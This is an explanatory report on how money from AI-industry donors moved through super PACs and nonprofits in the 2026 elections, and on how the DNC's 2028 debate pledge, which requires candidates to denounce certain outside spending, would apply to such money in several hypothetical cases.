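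The filings show that the committee had other income. Transformer lists $15.4 million from the nonprofit, $4.05 million from Public First PAC and about $250,000 from other donors. These add up to $19.7 million, about $1 million less than the $20.74 million Transformer gives for the committee's total receipts.

The tracker's list of top donors includes gifts as small as $1,000, so a missing large donor can't explain the gap. Refunds probably explain at least part of it. In its August letter, Jobs and Democracy PAC told the FEC that Bryson Gillette had refunded the full cost of an ad buy, and that the committee had reported the money as a refund, which counts towards receipts. Because a refund returns money that donors had already given, the right total for calculating shares is $19.7 million.

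| Method | Nonprofit's money in Jobs and Democracy | Share of $19.4M (Koltai's figures) | Share of $19.7M (filings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-payer | $15.4M | 79% | 78% |
| Proportional | About $16.2M | 84% | 82% |
| First-in-first-out | Up to $16.4M | 85% | 83% |

Public First PAC raised $4.91 million, according to Transformer, and $1 million of that came from the nonprofit. The proportional figure assumes that the nonprofit's money made up the same share, about 20%, of what the PAC passed on. The first-in-first-out figure is a maximum because some of the $1 million may have gone to Defending Our Values instead.

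We can narrow the range without choosing a method. The nonprofit gave its $1 million to Public First PAC on 24 February, according to Citation Needed. By 3 June the PAC had less than $90,000 left and had spent about $71,000 on running costs, so it must have passed on at least $840,000 of the nonprofit's money. Defending Our Values received a total of only $300,000 from the PAC, so at least $540,000 of it went to Jobs and Democracy. Including its direct gifts, the nonprofit supplied 81% to 83% of the money donors gave to Jobs and Democracy.

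The range is narrow because Public First PAC passed money on almost as soon as it arrived. Leading the Future held a large reserve, which makes it much harder to tell whose money it was spending. But the Public First chain still doesn't lead to a person, because about four-fifths of Jobs and Democracy's money traces back to an organisation that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

These shares also describe the committee's total income, which may differ from the money that paid for any one ad. The $2 million that Public First PAC sent on 12 June arrived after the Bores ads of 9 June had started, so it can't have paid for them unless the committee settled the bill late. Calculating each donor's share of the money for a single ad would require the committee's balance on the day it paid, which the public reports don't give.

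### Anthropic's restricted gifts

Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred its money from being spent on elections. The restriction covers both of the company's donations to Public First Action, which total $40 million. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the donations were exclusively for the group's public education and policy work, and that nobody may use the money to influence a federal, state or local election.

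When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift in February, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but it did not mention any limit on election spending. Bloomberg, the Washington Post, Transformer and others assumed the money would reach the super PACs. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

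An Anthropic spokesperson then said the company had barred use of the gift to influence "federal elections". The July statement also covers state and local races. The original terms may have been broader than the spokesperson said, or the parties may have widened them later. Anthropic has not published the agreement.

Transformer argued that the earlier silence had probably helped Public First. While everyone thought Anthropic was paying for its election work, the network looked like a match for Leading the Future, and that impression could attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians. This is plausible, but Transformer did not identify any donor or politician who acted on this mistaken belief.

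The restriction applies to the company but not to its employees. Amodei and five other Anthropic employees gave Public First PAC $3.15 million between April and June, 92% of what it raised in that period. At least $2.6 million of their money must have gone on to Jobs and Democracy, because the PAC did not have enough other money to cover its transfers.

#### Does the restriction make a difference?

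The usual objection is that money is interchangeable. For example, a nonprofit might have $40 million from other donors and plan to spend half on public education and half on election ads. If Anthropic then gave it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit could spend that money on the education campaign it had already planned and move the $20 million it saved into ads. Its ad budget would double to $40 million, even though none of Anthropic's money was spent on ads.

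How far this applies to Public First Action depends on what the group would have done without the gift. If it would have run a much smaller education campaign, the gift mostly paid for more education, but if it would have run the same campaign anyway, the gift freed up money for other uses. Only the group's leaders could know which is closer to the truth, and in April they declined to tell Transformer how much of the group's money could go to elections.

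The reply is that an organisation can honour a restriction on money by keeping that money in a separate account. Election law relies on the same idea when it lets hybrid PACs keep two accounts. The FEC filings of MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump hybrid PAC, show both of its accounts, so the Campaign Legal Center could report in a September complaint that the group held just over $400 million in its unlimited account and nothing in the other.

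Public First Action had enough money to do the same. If its announced total of $80 million is right, the roughly $60 million from donors other than Anthropic could have covered its transfers to the super PACs more than twice over. The group could easily have kept its promise to Anthropic, but outsiders can't check whether it did because it doesn't publish its accounts the way a hybrid PAC must.

Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Separate accounts can establish whose dollars bought an ad, but not how many ads would have run without the restricted gift. If Public First Action kept the money apart, Anthropic is not an original donor of the Bores ads, although its chief executive very probably is. Anthropic may still have made more ads possible.

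Tax law also gives the objection some support. Transformer explains that people usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work as less than half of its spending. Every dollar the group spends on education therefore raises the amount it may spend on elections. A group that spends $40 million on education can spend nearly $40 million on campaigns if other donors supply the campaign money. This follows from Transformer's description of the rule, but there is no evidence that Public First Action needed the higher limit.

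It can also be hard to tell education from campaigning. Public First Action said in ads that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer notes that an ad like this may not count as political activity for tax purposes, because it includes no instruction on how to vote. Most viewers would probably take it for a campaign ad. No public evidence shows that Anthropic's money paid for the ads, and whether it could have depends on how the gift agreement defines influencing an election.

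### The Delaware companies

All of this concerns where the money came from. There is a separate dispute about where Leading the Future's network sent it.

Committees must report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in a year, along with the purpose of the payment. In its 5 May complaint, the Campaign Legal Center pointed out that Think Big had made 97% of its payments to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had made 94% of its payments to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave addresses at mailbox services in Nevada. Neither had a website, and the Center found no client for either company outside the network.

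The two companies nevertheless appeared to provide almost everything a campaign might need, including television ads, text messages and consulting. The Campaign Legal Center argues that they are shells and that the super PACs were hiding who did the work. The complaint covered about $10.6 million. By late October, according to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept had counted $17.4 million paid to Summit Ridge and $21.3 million to Lantern. The total of $38.7 million is consistent with The Intercept's description of "more than $30 million".

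Using one main contractor is not suspicious in itself. Jobs and Democracy paid Bryson Gillette for television time, online ads and production, and its report doesn't list the firm's subcontractors either. The FEC has allowed such omissions since 1983, when it told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to itemise its media firm's payments to others. It reached that view because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The complaint says that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail these tests.

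Past cases give the Campaign Legal Center some support. In 2002 the FEC settled with the Senate campaign of Woody Jenkins, who admitted routing payments for phone calls through his media firm because the company making the calls had links to the white supremacist David Duke. In another case, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through one of its vendors, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign should have named him. In both cases, though, investigators could identify the person or company that the campaign had hidden, while the complaint against Think Big and American Mission names no hidden vendor.

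That gap could decide the case. The Campaign Legal Center filed a similar complaint about President Trump's 2020 campaign. In the lawsuit that followed, the Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that the campaign had hidden the final recipients of hundreds of millions of dollars by paying two affiliated firms. Three FEC commissioners had voted to dismiss the complaint, reasoning in part that a committee has to look past its vendor only when the vendor is a mere conduit for someone else.

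On that view, Think Big and American Mission would not be in violation if Lantern and Summit Ridge did real work of their own, such as planning the advertising. The Campaign Legal Center concedes in its new complaint that public records don't show whether either company has any employees. It calls the commissioners' view legally flawed, and its appeal was still pending when it filed the complaint.

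The shared registration date, the mailbox addresses and the lack of other clients are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that the companies did no work. Concealing wrongdoing also isn't the only possible motive. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that the real vendors might not want their names in FEC reports. A Democratic consultant, for instance, might worry about losing clients if people knew that she had worked on attacks against Bores. The law would still require the committee to name the vendor.

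Identifying the vendors would not reveal any new donors, but it would matter for the ban on coordination, because a campaign and a super PAC that use the same consultant may share plans through that person. The Campaign Legal Center argues that hiding vendors makes such links harder to detect. Its complaint does not accuse Think Big or American Mission of coordinating with anyone.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions but had earlier told Wired that its practices were legal, according to Bot Mutiny. Any formal answer to the complaint will stay confidential until the FEC closes the case. That could take a long time, because in late October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

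## What does the DNC's debate rule require of candidates?

The DNC's rule depends on who bought an ad, where it ran and which candidate it helped or hurt, so nobody has to trace the ad to its original donors to apply it. A rival campaign can usually learn those three facts within days from the ad's label and the buyer's spending report, well before any donor report comes out.

The rule is part of the Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge, which the DNC (2026) requires candidates to "sign and follow".

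### Which ads a candidate must denounce

According to the DNC's *2028 Democratic Primary Process*, a page on the party's website, an ad must meet three conditions:

- A super PAC or a 501(c)(4) group pays for it.
- It is a television, radio, digital, billboard or mail ad.
- It promotes the candidate's own bid for the nomination or opposes a Democratic rival's.

In the pledge, a candidate promises to denounce groups that pay for ads "promoting my presidential primary candidacy" or opposing "one or more of my Democratic opponents" (quoted in Greenwood, 2026, *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*).

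The first condition leaves out ads bought by companies (including limited liability companies, or LLCs), trade associations and labour unions, according to *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* (Moore, 2026). A union could therefore spend $5 million of its own money on ads for a candidate, and the candidate would not have to say anything about it. If the union gave the same $5 million to a super PAC that ran the same ads, the candidate would have to denounce the super PAC.

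Moore does not mention traditional or hybrid PACs, but the DNC defines a super PAC as a federal political committee that raises and spends money outside the federal limits on the size and source of contributions. A traditional PAC stays within those limits, so its ads appear to be exempt, however much it spends on them. The rule probably covers ads bought from a hybrid PAC's unlimited account.

| Who pays for the ad | Must it name its donors? | Does the rule cover the ad? |
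|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) group | Generally no | Yes |
| Hybrid PAC | Yes | Probably |
| Traditional PAC | Yes | No |
| Trade association or union | Generally no | No |
| Company, including an LLC | Generally no | No |

As the table shows, the rule covers a super PAC that names every donor but not a trade association that names none. Many accounts, including the DNC's own announcement and the headline of ABC News' *Democrats holding 12 debates in 2028 cycle, requiring candidates denounce 'dark money'* (2026), wrongly call it a rule about dark money. Schneid correctly describes a pledge to denounce both super PAC spending and dark money. The difference matters for a committee such as Think Big, whose money readers can trace to named people with some effort.

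The second condition limits the rule to advertising. Moore notes that it excludes text messages, door-to-door canvassing and robocalls, which can be a large part of a super PAC's work. An operative who has worked on presidential super PACs reminded Greenwood of Never Back Down, which supported Ron DeSantis for the Republican nomination in 2024. Besides running ads, it organised campaign-style events with DeSantis as a "special guest" and ran a large field operation in Iowa. If a super PAC ran similar events and field operations for a Democrat in 2028, the candidate would have to denounce it only if it also advertised. It probably would, if only to attract people to the events.

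The DNC's page does not define "digital". An ad that plays before an online video clearly counts, but it is less clear whether newer kinds of promotion do, such as paying an influencer for a friendly post.

The third condition may cover more than the legal definition of an independent expenditure, because the pledge refers only to promoting or opposing a candidacy and does not require an express call for votes. Suppose a 501(c)(4) group runs an ad in New Hampshire in spring 2027 that praises a governor's health care record without mentioning an election. The ad would probably not be an independent expenditure, but a rival could reasonably complain that it promotes the governor's candidacy. The DNC would then have to decide how to treat the ad, and its page gives no guidance on such cases.

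The rule exempts ads that only attack Republicans and all spending on the general election. Candidates also do not have to denounce an outside group, such as a super PAC, that only raises money and builds up its organisation during the primary to prepare for the general election.

### Who may complain and who decides

A candidate has to denounce an ad only after someone complains about it and the DNC upholds the complaint. Each campaign that signs the pledge names one person to deal with the DNC, and only that person may report an ad on the campaign's behalf. Voters, journalists, watchdog groups and candidates who haven't signed cannot file complaints.

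ABC News describes reporting as a duty, but the DNC says a campaign "may" report spending. If reporting is optional, an ad that plainly meets all three conditions still creates no obligation for anyone unless a campaign reports it. In principle, candidates who all had super PACs behind them could agree not to report one another. That agreement would be hard to maintain in a large field, since one candidate without a super PAC would have a strong incentive to report the rest.

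If the DNC agrees that an ad qualifies, it notifies the campaigns concerned and gives them a uniform statement to complete. The standard wording should stop candidates from issuing a denunciation that in effect thanks the ad's sponsor. The DNC will post complaints, its decisions and the completed statements on a public tracker on its website. It has not said on its page who will judge the complaints or whether a campaign can appeal.

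Who has to complete the statement depends on whether the ad is positive or negative. Suppose that 20 candidates have signed. If a super PAC's ad praises one of them, only that candidate has to denounce it. If the ad attacks one of them, the other 19 must all denounce it, including any who have never heard of the group.

The DNC does not explain the difference on its page, but there is an obvious reason. An ad that praises Garcia clearly benefits Garcia, whereas an attack on Garcia may help any of the other candidates, and the group behind it need not reveal which one it prefers. Making everyone respond means the DNC doesn't have to guess, but voters can then learn little from a candidate's name on the tracker about whether the candidate had anything to do with the ad.

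Many ads promote one candidacy and oppose another. For example, if an ad praised Garcia by comparison with a rival called Lee, the rule, read literally, would require every candidate except Lee to denounce it.

Candidates have to denounce each organisation only once. If a candidate denounces a super PAC in May 2027 over a $50,000 radio ad, the super PAC can spend $50 million on television ads for that candidate the following winter without the candidate having to denounce it again. The DNC's page also doesn't require candidates to ask an organisation to stop.

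Spending before a candidate enters the race also counts if a campaign reports it and the DNC finds that it qualifies. Without this provision, a super PAC could do its most useful work, introducing a candidate to voters, before there was a campaign to hold responsible. Otterbein (2026), in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*, reports that most of the likely candidates were expected to rely on super PACs. Some may therefore have to complete statements soon after they enter the race.

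The pledge is stricter about money from the party itself. Until a candidate is the presumptive nominee, the campaign may not agree with a Democratic Party committee to raise money jointly and share it. Nor may it request or approve ads from a state or local party in the five media. A campaign that makes a joint fundraising agreement must end it, and everyone who received money under it must refund the contributions. A campaign that requests or approves party ads must repay the party committee for them. If the party committee ran the ads without the campaign's approval, denouncing them is enough.

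The two parts of the pledge reflect what candidates can control. A campaign can turn down a party's help, so it has to pay the money back if it accepts. It can't control a super PAC, and ABC News explains that outside spending puts a candidate in breach only if the candidate fails to denounce it.

### The penalty and the missing deadlines

A candidate who does not comply is excluded from debates, but accounts differ on how long the exclusion lasts. ABC News reports that the candidate becomes ineligible for the next scheduled debate, while Moore says the exclusion lasts until the candidate complies.

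The DNC will check compliance before each debate, so under either version a candidate who kept refusing would keep missing debates. The versions differ for a candidate who misses the deadline for the June debate but completes the statement a week later, before the debate is held. That candidate might still get in under Moore's account but would have to wait until July under ABC's. The DNC's page does not make clear which account is correct.

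Missing a debate could hurt a candidate because there are few substitutes. The DNC plans 12 debates, five in 2027 and seven in 2028. It forbids candidates to answer questions on a shared stage anywhere else, and anyone who does so becomes ineligible for future DNC debates. A candidate who lost a place over the pledge could still appear alone at town halls but couldn't join a rival network's debate without risking exclusion from later DNC debates. Losing a place matters much less to a candidate who wouldn't have qualified anyway. Entry also depends on polling and other measures of support, such as grassroots fundraising, and the DNC will admit at most 20 people to each debate, over two nights if necessary.

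The DNC will announce the entry criteria for the first two debates, along with their dates and locations, in January 2027. It has promised deadlines for complaints only "in the coming months". How well the rule works will depend heavily on those deadlines, because a complaint that arrives after one debate's deadline affects only the next debate. If the deadline for the June debate were in mid-May, a super PAC could start advertising in late May, and the candidate it supports could appear on stage in June without having denounced the ads.

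A bigger gap comes at the end of the schedule. The DNC plans to hold its last debate in March 2028, though it has reserved the right to change this. Under the published procedure, a complaint made after the deadline for that debate could not keep a candidate out of any debate. A super PAC could therefore start advertising in April and support a candidate for the rest of the primary season without triggering an exclusion. The DNC could close the gap by adding a debate or another penalty.

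The text may also change. Several Democratic governors object to the pledge, and Kentucky's Andy Beshear spoke in early December of "active negotiations" with the DNC. But an unnamed DNC official insisted that the rules were final, according to *When the Rules Meet Reality* (Hornedo, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting.

### How the DNC arrived at the pledge

In September 2022 and again in February 2023, under chair Jaime Harrison, the DNC refused to let its Resolutions Committee vote on a measure against dark money in party primaries (Moore, 2025). In June 2025, after Harrison had left the post, Senator Bernie Sanders and seven Democratic senators called on the party to ban super PACs and dark money from its primaries. Harrison replied that party rules could not bind super PACs and told the senators to "just pass a damn bill", according to *DNC Chair Moves to Confront Corporate and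 Dark Money in 2028 Primaries* (Moore, 2025).

His successor, Ken Martin, took up the issue that August with a resolution committing the party to "eliminating unlimited corporate and dark money" from its presidential nominating process. End Citizens United's *ECU Celebrates DNC Move to Limit Corporate and Dark Money* (2025) reports that the DNC's resolutions panel approved it unanimously. The members then passed it. Larry Cohen, a DNC member who had campaigned for such a measure, told Common Dreams that it was "just a resolution of intent". A committee was to produce practical proposals within a year.

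The draft resolution did not explicitly mention super PACs. Moore asked at the time whether the eventual rule would apply to super PACs funded by billionaires, and whether money from a trade association would count as corporate. A task force sent its recommendations to Martin in late June 2026, and the DNC published the pledge five months later.

The pledge resolves Moore's questions by covering every super PAC, whether its donors are billionaires, companies or schoolteachers. That makes the rule much easier to apply, because the DNC does not have to trace chains of transfers or decide whose money is objectionable. But a company can still buy ads in its own name without triggering the rule, which is odd for a policy that began as an attack on corporate money.

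The finished rule is also milder than the model some reformers had in mind. Cohen suggested in 2025 that the DNC might require candidates to sign the People's Pledge, named after an agreement between Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren in their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts. Under that kind of agreement, candidates call on outside groups to stay out of the race. If a group spends money anyway, the candidate it helps typically gives the same amount, or an agreed share of it, to a charity of the opponent's choice. The DNC's pledge requires a signed statement from the candidate instead of a donation.

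The milder approach may explain why the pledge won such wide support. The DNC's *WTAS* (2026) includes endorsements from Sanders, Warren, the more moderate Representative Jason Crow, and Harrison, who praised a "bold and rigorous debate framework". Harrison could endorse the pledge without changing his mind much, because he had argued that the party could not control super PACs and the pledge doesn't try to.

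### Can a party set these terms?

The DNC says its charter empowers it to provide "a code of fair campaign practices" for presidential candidates. That phrase does not mention keeping candidates out of a debate for breaking the code. This may not matter much in practice, because the DNC organises the debates and already decides who gets in. The pledge therefore works as one more entry requirement, alongside polling and fundraising.

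The DNC has a similar debate requirement about contests that states hold early without its permission. Its delegate selection rules forbid candidates to campaign in those contests. To qualify for debates, candidates must also denounce anyone who campaigns there on their behalf.

A more serious objection would be constitutional. If Congress ordered candidates to denounce their supporters, courts would almost certainly strike down the law as compelled speech, and *Citizens United* protects outside groups' right to spend. Why may a party make this demand of candidates when Congress could not?

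In their April legal memo, *Constitutionality of State Party Actions to Induce Primary Candidates*, Sandler and Prasad (2026) consider the closely related question of whether state Democratic parties could press candidates to adopt the People's Pledge. They start from the fact that the First Amendment restrains the government but not private organisations, unless those organisations do a job that traditionally belongs to the state alone. Parties are normally private associations, with their own First Amendment rights to decide how they choose a nominee.

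Hosting a debate is not exclusively a government function. The memo relies on a case in which third-party candidates sued the Commission on Presidential Debates, a private organisation created by the two main parties, for excluding them from its general-election debates. A federal court in Washington ruled against them in 2016, partly because the First Amendment does not bind private organisations, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. On this reasoning, a state party could make the People's Pledge a condition of joining its debates.

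The exception is ballot access. In some states, a party controls who may appear on the primary ballot, and candidates have no other way onto it. The party is then running part of the state's election system and must follow the Constitution, so Sandler and Prasad conclude that it could not require the pledge for a place on the ballot.

The memo is the opinion of lawyers advising people who wanted to use such pledges, and it predates the DNC's rule by seven months, but its reasoning applies well to the rule. A candidate who refuses the DNC's pledge loses access to a debate stage but can still appear on primary ballots, collect votes and win delegates. The court's reasoning depended on who hosted the debate, not on how much it mattered to the candidates. That reasoning would apply even if, as a challenger might argue, exclusion is nearly as damaging as removal from the ballot because voters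 rarely choose someone they have never seen debate.

The DNC's legal position would be weaker if it extended the penalty beyond debates. Sandler and Prasad note that a party convention becomes state action when state law lets it pick the nominee and gives that nominee an automatic place on the general-election ballot. The Democratic National Convention plays a similar role in the presidential race. If the DNC refused to seat a candidate's delegates because the candidate had not denounced a super PAC, it could no longer argue that it was merely hosting a debate.

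## How would the rule treat an ad paid for with transferred money?

Whether a candidate must denounce an ad depends on which organisation paid for it, even if that organisation got the money from another super PAC. The DNC can therefore rule on a complaint without tracing donors. If Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million for ads praising a presidential candidate, the candidate would have to denounce Think Big. The candidate would not have to mention Leading the Future, or the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, who supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money.

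Denouncing the organisation that paid for an ad tells voters that the candidate disowns its ads, but doesn't reveal who donated the money. To expose the donor, somebody has to trace the money back through FEC reports, which isn't part of the pledge.

Nobody has yet had to apply the rule to AI money. The networks spent their money on congressional races, and Moore points out that the rule does not cover House or Senate primaries. As of early December 2026, neither network appears to have said what it will do in 2028, and no published analysis appears to apply the rule to AI groups. The six cases below are hypothetical, and their outcomes are inferences from the DNC's published wording unless a source is named.

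These cases could plausibly arise. Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and that would buy a lot of early advertising. The group may not want to spend the money that way, however. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

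Suppose, then, that 20 candidates have signed the pledge, and that two of them are called Garcia and Lee.

### Ads for and against a candidate

In May 2027 Leading the Future gives Think Big $5 million. Think Big spends it on television ads that praise Garcia's economic plans and never mention AI. The DNC's page is enough to show that the rule covers these ads, because Think Big is a super PAC, television is one of the five listed media, and the ads promote Garcia's candidacy. If a rival campaign complains and the DNC agrees, Garcia must denounce Think Big.

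Voters would learn Think Big's name immediately from the label on the ad, and then from its spending report, but they would wait longer to learn who funded it. In a year without regular federal elections, a super PAC that normally reports its donors quarterly does so only twice, by 31 July for the first half of the year and by 31 January for the second, unless it chooses to report monthly. The DNC plans its first two debates for June and July 2027, so Garcia could denounce Think Big and take part in both before any FEC report showed the $5 million transfer. If the money moved in July instead of May, the public might not learn of the transfer until the end of January 2028, after all five of the 2027 debates.

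Once the reports came out, a patient voter could trace the money from Think Big to Leading the Future and then to named people. If Jobs and Democracy PAC had bought the same ads, Garcia would have the same duty. But about four-fifths of that committee's money in 2026 came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors.

The DNC's public tracker might do more than the denunciation to help voters learn who funded the ads. The DNC says the tracker will include all submitted complaints, and a rival campaign would have an obvious motive to write in its complaint that the president of OpenAI had helped to fund the group behind Garcia's ads. Whether voters would see the donor's name there depends on how the DNC posts complaints. It has not said whether it will publish each one in full or only record that it received one.

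Now suppose Think Big attacks Lee, who wants strict rules for AI companies. All 19 of Lee's rivals, including Garcia, must denounce Think Big. The page is again enough to decide the case. The 19 statements would not show which candidate Leading the Future preferred. It might not prefer anyone, since a network that fears regulation could be content with any nominee except Lee.

Ads from the networks' Republican committees could trigger the same duty. The rule exempts ads that target only Republicans, but not Republican groups' ads against Democrats. If American Mission ran ads telling conservative viewers that Lee would wreck the American AI industry, the rule, read literally, would require Lee's 19 rivals to denounce American Mission, which most Democrats would probably do gladly.

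The order in which a super PAC runs its ads also matters, because a candidate has to denounce each organisation only once, and the DNC's page does not distinguish between attacks and praise. A candidate who has denounced Think Big for attacking Lee therefore does not have to denounce it again when it starts praising that candidate.

A super PAC could exploit this by spending $10,000 on a radio ad against a minor candidate, waiting for the other 19 to denounce it, and then spending $5 million supporting Garcia. The tracker would show Garcia's denunciation alongside 18 others, all made before the group had done anything for Garcia. Someone would have to report the radio ad, but any campaign that has signed the pledge may do that, including Garcia's.

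### A funder that buys no ads

If Leading the Future again left other committees to buy the ads, it could be the largest source of outside money in the race without any candidate having to name it in a denunciation.

A rival might try to argue that the pledge also covers the group that put up the money. As Greenwood quotes it, the pledge requires candidates to denounce groups that "pay for" advertising, and in everyday English that could include the funder. Koltai uses the phrase this way, writing that Leading the Future's money "ultimately paid for" ads that Think Big and American Mission ran. The rival could add that the DNC allows campaigns to report "raising or spending" that they believe violates the pledge.

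The argument is weak. The DNC defines the pledge as covering spending "on television, radio, digital, billboard, or mail advertising", and a payment to another committee is not spending on advertising. "Raising" most naturally refers to the joint fundraising agreements with party committees that the pledge also forbids.

The wider reading would also be hard to limit. If Leading the Future pays for Think Big's ads, then perhaps Andreessen Horowitz does too, and the DNC would have to choose a method of tracing pooled money before it could decide whose ads they were. The DNC would very probably reject the complaint, but a sentence defining "pay for" would remove any doubt.

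A candidate could even denounce Think Big and praise Leading the Future in the same week. Nothing on the DNC's page forbids it.

Public First Action also runs ads under its own name, as it did for Representative Josh Gottheimer. If it ran qualifying ads in the presidential primary, candidates would have to denounce the nonprofit itself.

### A new committee with the same funder

Suppose Garcia denounces Think Big in May. In October, Leading the Future gives $5 million to a newly registered super PAC, Brighter Tomorrow, which runs ads for Garcia. Does Garcia have to make a second denunciation?

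The DNC says that candidates need to denounce "a specific organization's outside spending" only once, but its page does not define an organisation. The natural reading is that Brighter Tomorrow is a new organisation, because it has its own name, treasurer and FEC registration, so Garcia must denounce it too. The word "specific" supports this reading, as does the ease of applying it, since anyone can check a registration in a minute.

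The rule could instead treat the whole network as one organisation. Leading the Future gives some grounds for this, since it has announced a single fundraising total for itself and its affiliates. Garcia's statement about Think Big would then cover Brighter Tomorrow, Leading the Future and every other committee in the network.

The rule would require less of a candidate if it treated the committees in a network as one, which is what people who worry about layered networks usually want regulators to do. If four committees in one network advertised for Garcia, treating them separately would require four denunciations, each with its own round of publicity, while treating them as one would require a single denunciation for the entire primary season.

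Treating the network as one organisation would help voters, because the DNC would have to decide publicly which committees belonged together. But it would often have to decide without evidence. If Brighter Tomorrow registered in October 2027 and reported twice a year, it would not list its donors until 31 January 2028. Treating the committees separately avoids that problem and is the better reading of the current text.

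The rule also gives a network that cares about Garcia's reputation a reason to keep using its old committee. Once Garcia has denounced Think Big, Think Big can keep spending without embarrassing Garcia again, but Garcia would have to denounce each new committee.

A new committee can gain time, because a complaint that misses one debate's deadline counts only towards the next. Think Big could do this only once, but a network with several committees could do it before several debates. The gain is small if it only postpones a denunciation by a month or so.

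Building the Future, a new committee in Leading the Future's network, started advertising for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, too late for its donors to appear in that quarter's report. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing her. There is no evidence that the network timed the ads to delay disclosure, and it may have just decided late to support Graham.

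The DNC could settle the question when the first case arises, since it has promised to adjust its debate process "as appropriate, and always transparently". But candidates would presumably prefer to know beforehand if their place on stage depended on the answer.

### Companies and trade associations

Every transfer so far has ended at a super PAC. Suppose instead that Leading the Future gives $5 million to a trade association, which buys television ads for Garcia under its own name. This transfer does change the outcome. Nobody has to denounce the ads, because the money has moved out of the two kinds of organisation that the rule covers.

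A company could also fill the same role, but only if it bought the ads itself rather than working as a contractor. If Think Big hired Lantern Production Consultants, its main contractor in 2026, to make ads for Garcia, the ads would still be Think Big's, and Garcia would have to denounce Think Big. The dispute over whether Lantern hid the real vendors would not change that.

An organisation that falls outside the DNC's rule is still subject to federal law, and three requirements matter here.

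A group generally must register as a political committee under federal law if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections and its major purpose is electing or defeating candidates. The Supreme Court added the major-purpose test in *Buckley*. An established trade association that spends most of its budget on lobbying and conferences does not meet that test, even if it buys some election ads.

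By contrast, a company formed in April 2027 that does nothing except spend $5 million on ads for Garcia ought to register. Because it took $5 million from one donor, it would then also fit the DNC's definition of a super PAC, and Garcia would have to denounce it.

In principle, then, the exemption for companies does not protect a mere front, but someone has to establish the company's major purpose. The FEC can take years to resolve a case, even when it has enough commissioners to act. The DNC could judge for itself, but its page doesn't specify whether it would treat an unregistered company as a super PAC or accept the company's description of itself.

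A company or association that spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures must report them to the FEC, and its larger purchases are subject to the same 24-hour and 48-hour deadlines as a super PAC's. It must also name anyone who gave it more than $200 to pay for such ads, but not members who only paid their dues. If Leading the Future gave the $5 million expressly for election ads, its name should appear in the association's report. Leading the Future would have to list the payment in its own report either way.

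Money from Public First Action would be harder to trace. If it gave the association money for general purposes, FEC filings might not show the gift. Nonprofits list their larger grants in their annual tax returns, but with the usual extension, a return for 2027 may not be due until November 2028, long after the primary.

Finally, the law bans giving in another person's name. If Leading the Future gave a company $5 million to pass to Think Big as the company's own gift, both would probably be breaking the law. The ban applies less clearly if the company buys the ads itself, because no committee receives a contribution from it. A regulator could still argue that the payment to the company was a disguised contribution, but that would be harder to establish.

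A real trade association could still take the money, report the ads and spare Garcia a denunciation. An operative who has worked on presidential super PACs told Greenwood that campaigns and super PACs would have to "get a bit more creative", and this is one lawful way to do it. The practical obstacle is the association's members, which are companies that deal with politicians of both parties. Many of them would not want their association to pick a side in a Democratic primary.

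### A thank-you to a governor

Now suppose Lee is a governor who signs an AI safety law in the spring of 2027. A 501(c)(4) group that campaigned for the law spends $2 million on television ads thanking Lee for keeping children safe from dangerous AI. The ads don't mention the presidency. Would the rule require Lee to denounce the group?

The ads meet the rule's conditions on buyer and medium. The remaining condition is that they promote Lee's *candidacy*, and the DNC's page gives no test for that.

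Lee's campaign would say that the ads concern a law. Advocacy groups often thank governors, and if any praise counted as promotion, governors would have to denounce their allies for agreeing with them, a problem that candidates who hold no office would rarely face. Lee's rivals would reply that voters who like what they hear about Lee as governor will also like Lee as a candidate, and that any group could avoid the rule by leaving out one word.

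A similar dispute arose in federal law. In *Buckley* the Supreme Court confined some of the rules to ads with express phrases such as "vote for", and advertisers learned to avoid those phrases. In 2002 Congress adopted a broader test for ads by state and local parties, covering any ad that "promotes or supports" a candidate or "attacks or opposes" one. The Court held the next year, in *McConnell v. FEC*, that those words were clear enough to apply. The DNC rule also uses "promotes", which helps Lee's rivals. But it refers to promoting a candidacy, while Congress referred to promoting a candidate, and that difference helps Lee.

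The DNC could reasonably look at where the ads ran. If the group bought time only in Lee's own state while legislators were still trying to amend the law, the ads had an obvious purpose apart from the presidential race. Such a purpose is hard to see if the group bought time in another state with an early primary, where Lee can't sign bills. Whether Lee had entered the race yet would matter little, since ads that ran before then also count.

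Voters would also learn least from the government in this case. The ads are not independent expenditures, so the group files no 48-hour report, and in spring 2027 the first primary is too far away for them to count as electioneering communications. The FEC might never learn of them. If a rival campaign complained, the DNC's tracker could become the only official public record of the ads, though it would not show who funded the group.

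### The cases side by side

| Hypothetical case | Who must denounce whom? | What do voters learn about the source? | Does the DNC's page settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future funds Think Big, which praises Garcia | Garcia denounces Think Big | Think Big's name at once, Leading the Future's from later FEC reports | Yes |
| Think Big attacks Lee | Lee's 19 rivals denounce Think Big | The same, but not whom the funder prefers | Yes |
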